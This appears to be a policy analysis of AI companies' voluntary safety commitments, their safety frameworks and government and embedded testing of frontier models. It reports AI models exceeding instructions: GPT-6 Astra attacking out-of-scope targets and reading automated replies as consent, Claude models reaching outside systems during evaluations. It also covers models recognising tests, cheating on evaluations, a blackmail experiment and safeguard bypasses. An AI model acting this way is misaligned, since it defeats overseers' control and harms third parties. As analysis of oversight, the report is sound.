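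Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the opposite happened in the chemical industry, where heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care.

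### What the scores cannot tell us

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, though the company may have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and a developer has reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights, because those details could help someone steal them.

A point is also limited evidence that a company kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues accepted the companies' own accounts and left out leaks and press reports. They also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

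The overall score weights all 30 questions equally, so it is a weak measure of how safe a company is. All 16 companies describe what their models can do, which is useful to the public but also helps sell the product. They get as much credit for this as they would for a programme to detect insider threats, which hardly any of them had documented.

The promises were also vague, which made them harder to score. The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, and Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a main reason. The commitments also formally applied only to models more powerful than those of 2023 or, for later signatories, more powerful than the company's own best model. To get around this limit, the researchers scored each company's flagship model.

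The study's largest gap is that it has no baseline, so it cannot show how many of the companies would have done the same things without promising anything. For instance, OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company promised the White House that it would use such experts. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that readers can see whether the promise changed anything. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments next to what the company has done about it.

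Some practices have changed since the end of 2024. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information on flaws in models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it said that members had successfully done so, but it did not specify which companies had shared what, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine leading developers. A new scoring exercise might well award more points for information sharing, but outsiders would still know little about what the companies had shared.

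### Which companies published a safety framework?

The central promise made at Seoul is easier to check, because the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Twenty companies had signed by then. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, keeps a list of their frameworks.

About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other seven signatories had published nothing. About half of the signatories had therefore delivered a finished document roughly on time.

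| Signatories | Early 2025 | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Published | Published, with later revisions (June 2026) |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver | Published | Published (December 2025) |
| xAI | Draft | Published (June 2026) |
| Nvidia | None | Published (December 2025) |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | No framework for severe risks (December 2025) |
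| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | None (June 2026) |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None (December 2025) |

xAI was late twice. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had set itself a new date of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that as well, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It has since published one. Nvidia's framework appeared on METR's list by December 2025, which brought the total to twelve.

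Published counts of signatories without a framework differ slightly because people treat IBM and Samsung differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including both companies, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

Mistral and Zhipu have most clearly broken their promises, since both still train large models and, in June 2026, were 16 months late in publishing their safety frameworks. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the riskiest models supply a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. It may therefore have given the regulator a framework that the public cannot read, but at Seoul it promised to publish one. Companies that no longer compete at the frontier have a better excuse, because the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it,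 covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company without such a model could argue that it has nothing to assess.

A company may publish a framework without fully following it. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had each implemented most of their framework, while the institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

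### How good are the frameworks?

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit.

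The criteria fall under four headings:

- Risk identification covers whether a developer looks for unknown dangers as well as the familiar ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, and what measurable result would trigger action.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the developer will check that they keep working.
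- Risk governance covers who makes the decision, who can challenge it and who audits it.

Under the second heading, SaferAI wants each threshold to work as an "if-then" rule. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of how well it helps novices make a pathogen, then the safeguards must reach a certain score on a test of how well they block such help. The developer should also explain why that level of protection keeps the remaining risk below its own limit, and should pause if it cannot achieve that level.

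Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments to steps that would set them back, for instance by promising only that they "may consider" a pause. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

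Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are harsh on a young field. Nuclear operators have had decades to write their procedures, and some of the measurements that SaferAI asks for don't yet exist for AI. But inexperience explains only part of the result. A developer that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between that score and the median was widest for governance, where companies could borrow existing practices from other industries.

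The Future of Life Institute's grades are more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute used SaferAI's four headings but had seven outside experts do the grading, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance scholar Robert Trager. They graded each company's framework against an absolute standard, without fixed weights for the headings, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. Z.ai and Alibaba got D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

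Z.ai and Alibaba have published no framework, and the institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. The panel therefore judged xAI's published framework to be worth only a third of a grade more than having none.

The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so it is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do. This affects the overall grades more than the marks for frameworks. On frameworks, the panel's ranking of the leading developers broadly agrees with earlier work by SaferAI.

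Neither exercise can show whether a company would follow its framework under pressure. SaferAI graded what the documents contain and warns that they may not reflect what companies do.

### Late, broken or rewritten?

A company breaches a promise when it fails to do what it promised. Delivering late and changing the promise itself are different, though critics tend to call any disappointment a broken promise. Which category a case falls into depends heavily on the wording of the original commitment, as three disputes show.

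#### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Members of the public could use it straight away, but Google did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. The first version had little detail. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available.

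In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google reported publicly on its model's abilities and limitations, as it had promised the White House and the other parties at Seoul, but it did so late. Neither text set a deadline. The parliamentarians still had a point, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model, and a company that can label a widely available model "experimental" can postpone the report indefinitely. A promise to publish on the day of release, however the company describes the release, would have settled the argument.

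#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the policy, the company pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

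Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also considered some safeguards in its earlier policy too demanding for one company to achieve alone. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

This reasoning matches the two-developer game, in which skipping tests is always the better choice for each developer, and it is sound if rivals would continue regardless. However, Anthropic knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. The new version also makes it harder to get Anthropic's rivals to promise a pause, because each can now cite Anthropic's change as a reason not to.

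Anthropic announced this revision and gave reasons for it, as the Seoul text requires when a company alters its approach. But companies also promised at Seoul to stop if safeguards can't keep a model below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. If Anthropic passed such a threshold and carried on because a rival was close behind, it would breach the Seoul commitment as written. It could reply that the same text allows its approach to evolve, and no outside body could settle the dispute.

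Companies also revise their promises so often that they are hard to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change, and that without a change log, outsiders struggle to tell sensible updates from backtracking.

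Anthropic was more open than most about its change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. At least one reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, so it evidently saw some value in the rest of the document.

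#### OpenAI's delayed notice to Australia

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian government portal, and OpenAI was slow to tell the government. Governments need to know about such incidents quickly so they can find out what the agent saw or changed and fix the weakness that let it in.

OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's spring 2026 survey that no written policy required it to notify any external body of a serious incident, yet it's difficult to find a promise that the company broke. In 2023 it told the White House that it would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", but gave no deadline. The Seoul commitments repeat the phrase about working towards information sharing, and add that companies should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, which for OpenAI means the US government.

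OpenAI was therefore late in delivering something it had promised only in very loose terms. This was probably a worse failure than Google's missing model card, although Google's promise was clearer. It is not clear that American state laws would have helped. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and the reports go to the state. Unless a developer promises to tell any affected government within a fixed number of hours or days, it can delay without formally breaking a promise.

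### How much credit do the promises deserve?

The best argument for voluntary promises is how quickly published frameworks became normal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023 and the first example to September of that year. A little over two years later there were twelve frameworks. The Midas Project says many of them address serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers, in a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. This is progress, though the same group found plenty to criticise.

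Publishing a safety framework also has benefits that the grades don't measure. Anthropic's pledge to pause was in a public document, so researchers could see that the company had dropped it. A company that had never published a framework could have made the same decision unnoticed. Several laws now require developers to publish frameworks, and the frameworks companies had already published gave legislators working examples to start from.

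The Seoul pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before the summit. Governments at Seoul were partly asking other companies to do what these three had already done.

For the rest, the timing is quite strong evidence that the pledge mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Nearly all of those were on METR's list by about March, so at least six companies published a framework within a few weeks of the Paris deadline. Some of the six might have written theirs because of the EU's upcoming duties for developers of general-purpose models, but those duties did not begin until August.

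Signing the pledge made no visible difference among five Chinese companies. Zhipu signed at the Seoul summit and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. None of the five is known to have published a framework. Most of the companies that did publish one are American, and they had other reasons to do so, including the prospect of regulation and the expectations of customers and staff. The pledge seems to have given these companies a deadline, which was not enough on its own for the others.

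The Seoul pledge probably prompted or sped up between six and nine of the twelve frameworks. It deserves much less credit for their content, since the median score of 18% suggests that many companies wrote them cautiously. The effect of the White House commitments is even harder to estimate, because they covered so many things at once, set no deadlines and came with no record of what the companies had been doing before.

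The effect of any promise about frameworks will also become harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. A developer that updates its framework in 2026 may be keeping its promise or preparing to comply with the law, and the document will look much the same either way.

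## Have voluntary agreements led to meaningful testing of high-risk systems?

Voluntary agreements have given outside testers early access to several of the most capable models, and developers have fixed flaws that those testers found. But there is little public evidence that an outside test has delayed or stopped a release. The high-risk systems here are frontier models that could cause serious damage on their own or help someone carry out a serious attack.

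### Six criteria for a meaningful test

A developer could truthfully say that outsiders had tested its model if a consultant had spent an afternoon with it the day before launch. To be useful, a test should meet six criteria:

- The test covers the relevant risks, including what the model does unprompted as well as what a malicious user could do with it.
- The tester has deep enough access to find serious problems.
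- There is enough time before release to run the test, check surprising results and fix what it finds.
- The tester is independent of the developer, both financially and in its choice of methods.
- A bad result has consequences, such as stronger safeguards, a narrower release or no release.
- The tester publishes the results, with enough detail for others to judge them.

These criteria can conflict. Publishing every detail of a successful attack would help attackers. Evaluators who work inside a company see the most, but they need its goodwill to stay there.

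### How government testing began

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) test their models before release. UK AISI reported the following February that it had begun testing models before release, but that spring it was still unclear how many developers were cooperating. In April, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Haven (2024) wrote in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had shared any beforehand.

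Some of the difficulty was practical. A company has to give outsiders secure access to a valuable unreleased model and fit their testing into its launch schedule. Each additional institute that wants access adds to the company's work.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test models before and after release. The parties didn't publish the full agreements, and Haven noted that the press release left open what would count as a serious finding and what would happen if a company ignored one.

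The British and American AI safety institutes later tested models before release, publishing a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another of OpenAI's o1 in December. By the end of the year, OpenAI had given governments the kind of access that was in doubt in June.

Some later tests led to fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the system and later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. Its staff first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with another technique and got past the system's protections about half the time. An attacker who did the same could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI presents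 this as a case of outside testing making its products more secure. But CAISI found the flaws after release, and a shorter investigation might have ended with its first, mistaken conclusion.

UK AISI reportedly found weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, which the developer fixed before launch. The institute also tests how well safeguards resist determined attackers. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Outside testing probably contributed to the improvement, but developers also had their own reasons to make their models harder to misuse.

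Fixing such flaws is usually in the developer's interest, because closing a security hole makes a product easier to sell and may take days instead of months. These cases are therefore good evidence that outside testers find real problems, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if the only adequate response were a long delay.

### What can the institutes test today?

UK AISI and CAISI still test unreleased models only with the developer's agreement. OpenAI describes its arrangements with both as voluntary. As of September 2025, OpenAI's work with CAISI covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, other national security matters, and the security of OpenAI's products.

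UK AISI now gets fairly deep access from the companies that cooperate most. It has tested OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities in May 2026.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so the institutes can test them without permission, but only once it is too late to stop their release. UK AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, withholding a dangerous closed model will delay access to similar capabilities for only a limited time, unless developers of open models also withhold theirs.

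The share of frontier releases that outsiders tested beforehand would be a good measure of the agreements' success. Public information supports only a partial count, because testers don't publish everything. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least seven models that UK AISI is publicly known to have tested:

| Model | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|
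| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Timing not stated in its summary |
| GPT-5.5 | Timing not stated in its summary |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Timing not stated in its summary |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Timing not stated in its summary |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |

Three of the seven models therefore had confirmed government testing before release, and the true number may be higher. The table can't show the share of all frontier releases that were tested, because it leaves out every model that UK AISI has not publicly discussed. The institute's list of publications includes no separate evaluation of a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind says UK AISI has tested its models too, so some tests may have taken place without a published evaluation that would let the public check the results.

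Private firms also test some of these models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes an evaluation carried out with OpenAI in which Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is useful independent evidence of a jump in ability, but it doesn't add to the count of tested models, because UK AISI had already tested Astra.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

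In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later described GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, so Mythos Preview was evidently the first.

An attack with many steps is a demanding test because one failure can end it. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, success at one doesn't affect the next, and the model gets a single try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete only about 3% of its attempts (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). To complete 30%, it would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. Real agents can often retry failed steps, so Mythos Preview may have been less reliable than that at individual steps, but then it had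 to recover from its mistakes.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 fit a true rate between about 7% and 65%. The result showed that the model could complete the attack, which matters more for safety than the exact rate because an attacker can try again.

The network was also easier to break into than many real ones. UK AISI itself described it as "weakly defended", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test gave little evidence of whether the model could get into a well-run bank or power company.

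The Mythos Preview evaluation does well on independence, coverage of cyber risk and publication. However, UK AISI's summary describes what the model could do without linking the finding to any decision by Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the test changed the release.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its instructions

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for a different danger, that the model would go beyond the limits of its assigned job. The institute ran the test before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and it published the results after the launch, on 28 September.

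Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI gave the model a simulated security task in which only some targets were in scope, with the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity switched off. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install, and the testers measured how often the model completed one against targets outside the scope. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, they also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for another route.

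GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. UK AISI then changed the instructions to limit the task explicitly to a list of local components, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Vague instructions therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Asking permission is usually a good sign in an agent, but it offers little protection if the agent treats a non-answer as consent.

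OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. The test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and the opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time and that Astra never did. It called Astra its "most aligned model".

Both sets of results could be correct. The tests used different tasks, and a model that has learned to behave well in situations like the Hugging Face incident may still behave badly elsewhere. Astra may also have been better at recognising that one of them was a test. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

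A score of zero is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean trials, the rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million uses. Showing that a failure is very rare takes a great many trials that resemble how people will use the model.

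UK AISI's findings don't appear to have changed the Astra release much. OpenAI added substantial protections before the launch, after concluding that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. But it attributes that rating to its own investigation, in which Astra found and combined flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, including its reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. UK AISI had the model before launch and may have influenced these decisions privately. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw, but warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

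### A harder network that lasted one test

UK AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

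GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in every attempt it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

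UK AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were watching the network, and that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. But the institute didn't think it had found the limit of what the models could do, and a larger budget or a skilled human helper might have improved the results.

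As with GPT-6 Astra, the public learned of the test results after the launch. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before UK AISI published the results on 1 December. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public model had tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance and required extra security checks for anyone wanting wider access. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have released the model differently without the institute's test.

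The test did affect people defending computer networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and told organisations to disconnect any systems that don't need to be online. Officials had also given the prime minister the findings before a speech on keeping AI under human control. At present, government testing may be most valuable for giving other people some time to prepare for a model, even if nobody can require its developer to wait.

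The speed of the result is a problem for anyone who wants to write a fixed test into an agreement. The institute had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, but the test cannot distinguish a model that succeeds every time from a more dangerous one.

### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest case in 2026 of a test stopping a release involved a company's own internal tests. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, broadly the same problem that UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market.

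OpenAI gave up a product launch without a legal order, which is a point in favour of voluntary safety testing. Unlike outsiders, internal testers can see a model throughout its training and raise concerns with the people who decide on the launch. A company may also reasonably act faster on its own results than on an outsider's.

But outsiders had little information to judge the decision by. OpenAI chose the tests, decided how much misbehaviour to accept, and could have decided otherwise. Its incentives in September were also unusual. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, and governments and journalists were watching closely, so another serious incident could have done the company great harm. A company might decide differently with no recent incident and less scrutiny, or with a competitor about to launch.

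OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report. It may have had time to correct the problem, but the Zero Energy result doesn't show whether it did, because that test measured the new model's ability to break into a network it had permission to attack. Showing that GPT-6.2 Astra keeps to its instructions would require a test like the one UK AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra.

Outside testers, including UK AISI, CAISI and private evaluators, cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. They can warn the developer and sometimes publish a result that embarrasses it.

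### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could examine how a company trains and uses its models internally, which tests of a finished model mostly don't cover. The White House accord, signed later that month, contained a looser promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

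The parties soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

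A company's worry about trade secrets is understandable, but details of how it trained a model can be valuable to competitors and also help explain why the model deceives people. If the company alone decides which details are secret, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding while leaving the finding in place.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Under these terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

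A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first embedded assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is examining the internal workings of models during training.

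The terms at the two companies differ considerably, and both differ from those of a government test:

| Criterion | UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks outside the model's instructions | The company's risks and safety practices more broadly | Models secretly working against their developer |
| Access | Model with cyber safeguards off | Similar to internal risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records; pre-approved staff |
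| Time | Before release | Began by October 2026 | Four months |
| Independence | Government body | Non-profit chosen by Anthropic | Research organisation chosen by OpenAI |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |
| Publication | After launch | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

The blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful but fall well short of the freedom to ask any colleague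 and report the answer.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

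Staff may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators even when they are allowed to. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage other employees from volunteering information. Evaluators depend on that information to know where to look.

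The amount of time outside researchers get inside a company also matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers' own report acknowledges the problem. Apollo's four months should allow a more careful investigation.

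Anthropic's arrangements also vary in independence. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, has less access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

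Outside reviews have produced some public scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI that automates AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. On 5 November, METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, which led to calls for new regulation. Outsiders learned things from these reviews that they would have struggled to learn from a model's test scores. But the May review appeared about three months after the report it examined, too late to inform the decisions the report supported.

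Amodei (2026) has since gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to make embedded evaluators part of federal law, along with requirements for testing and auditing. The proposal implies that even the company with the more generous programme doesn't think voluntary access is enough.

### What can a good test miss?

Even a tester with full access could get misleading results. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to show that results apply outside the settings tested. This is harder for an agent with tools than for a chatbot, and harder still when many agents work together, because more can vary from one run to the next.

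A model may also recognise that it is in a test. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results. In an earlier experiment, the institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Test awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that treats its environment as simulated might take risks that it would avoid in a customer's network, so the test would overstate the danger. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs of test awareness, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

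Models can cheat on capability tests too. UK AISI found some cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a fault in the test may get a high score for a skill it doesn't have. Low scores can also mislead, since UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed how capable they appeared. A developer and an institute could therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions because one stopped the test earlier.

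In July 2025, UK AISI criticised some other researchers' tests of whether models scheme, that is, secretly pursue aims that their developers don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that many such studies relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers repeatedly closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Defenders of this approach say that an extreme scenario can reveal a danger worth knowing about, even if it doesn't show how often the danger will arise.

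UK AISI's Astra study avoids some of these faults. It compared three models and checked whether clearer instructions removed the behaviour. A difference between 29.2% and 6.3% under the same conditions is more informative than a single alarming transcript, but customers still can't infer from it how often Astra would exceed its instructions at work.

### Tests that reached the outside world

In the summer of 2026, some tests of dangerous capabilities affected people who had no part in them. In July, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, because a mistake had left a testing environment connected to the internet.

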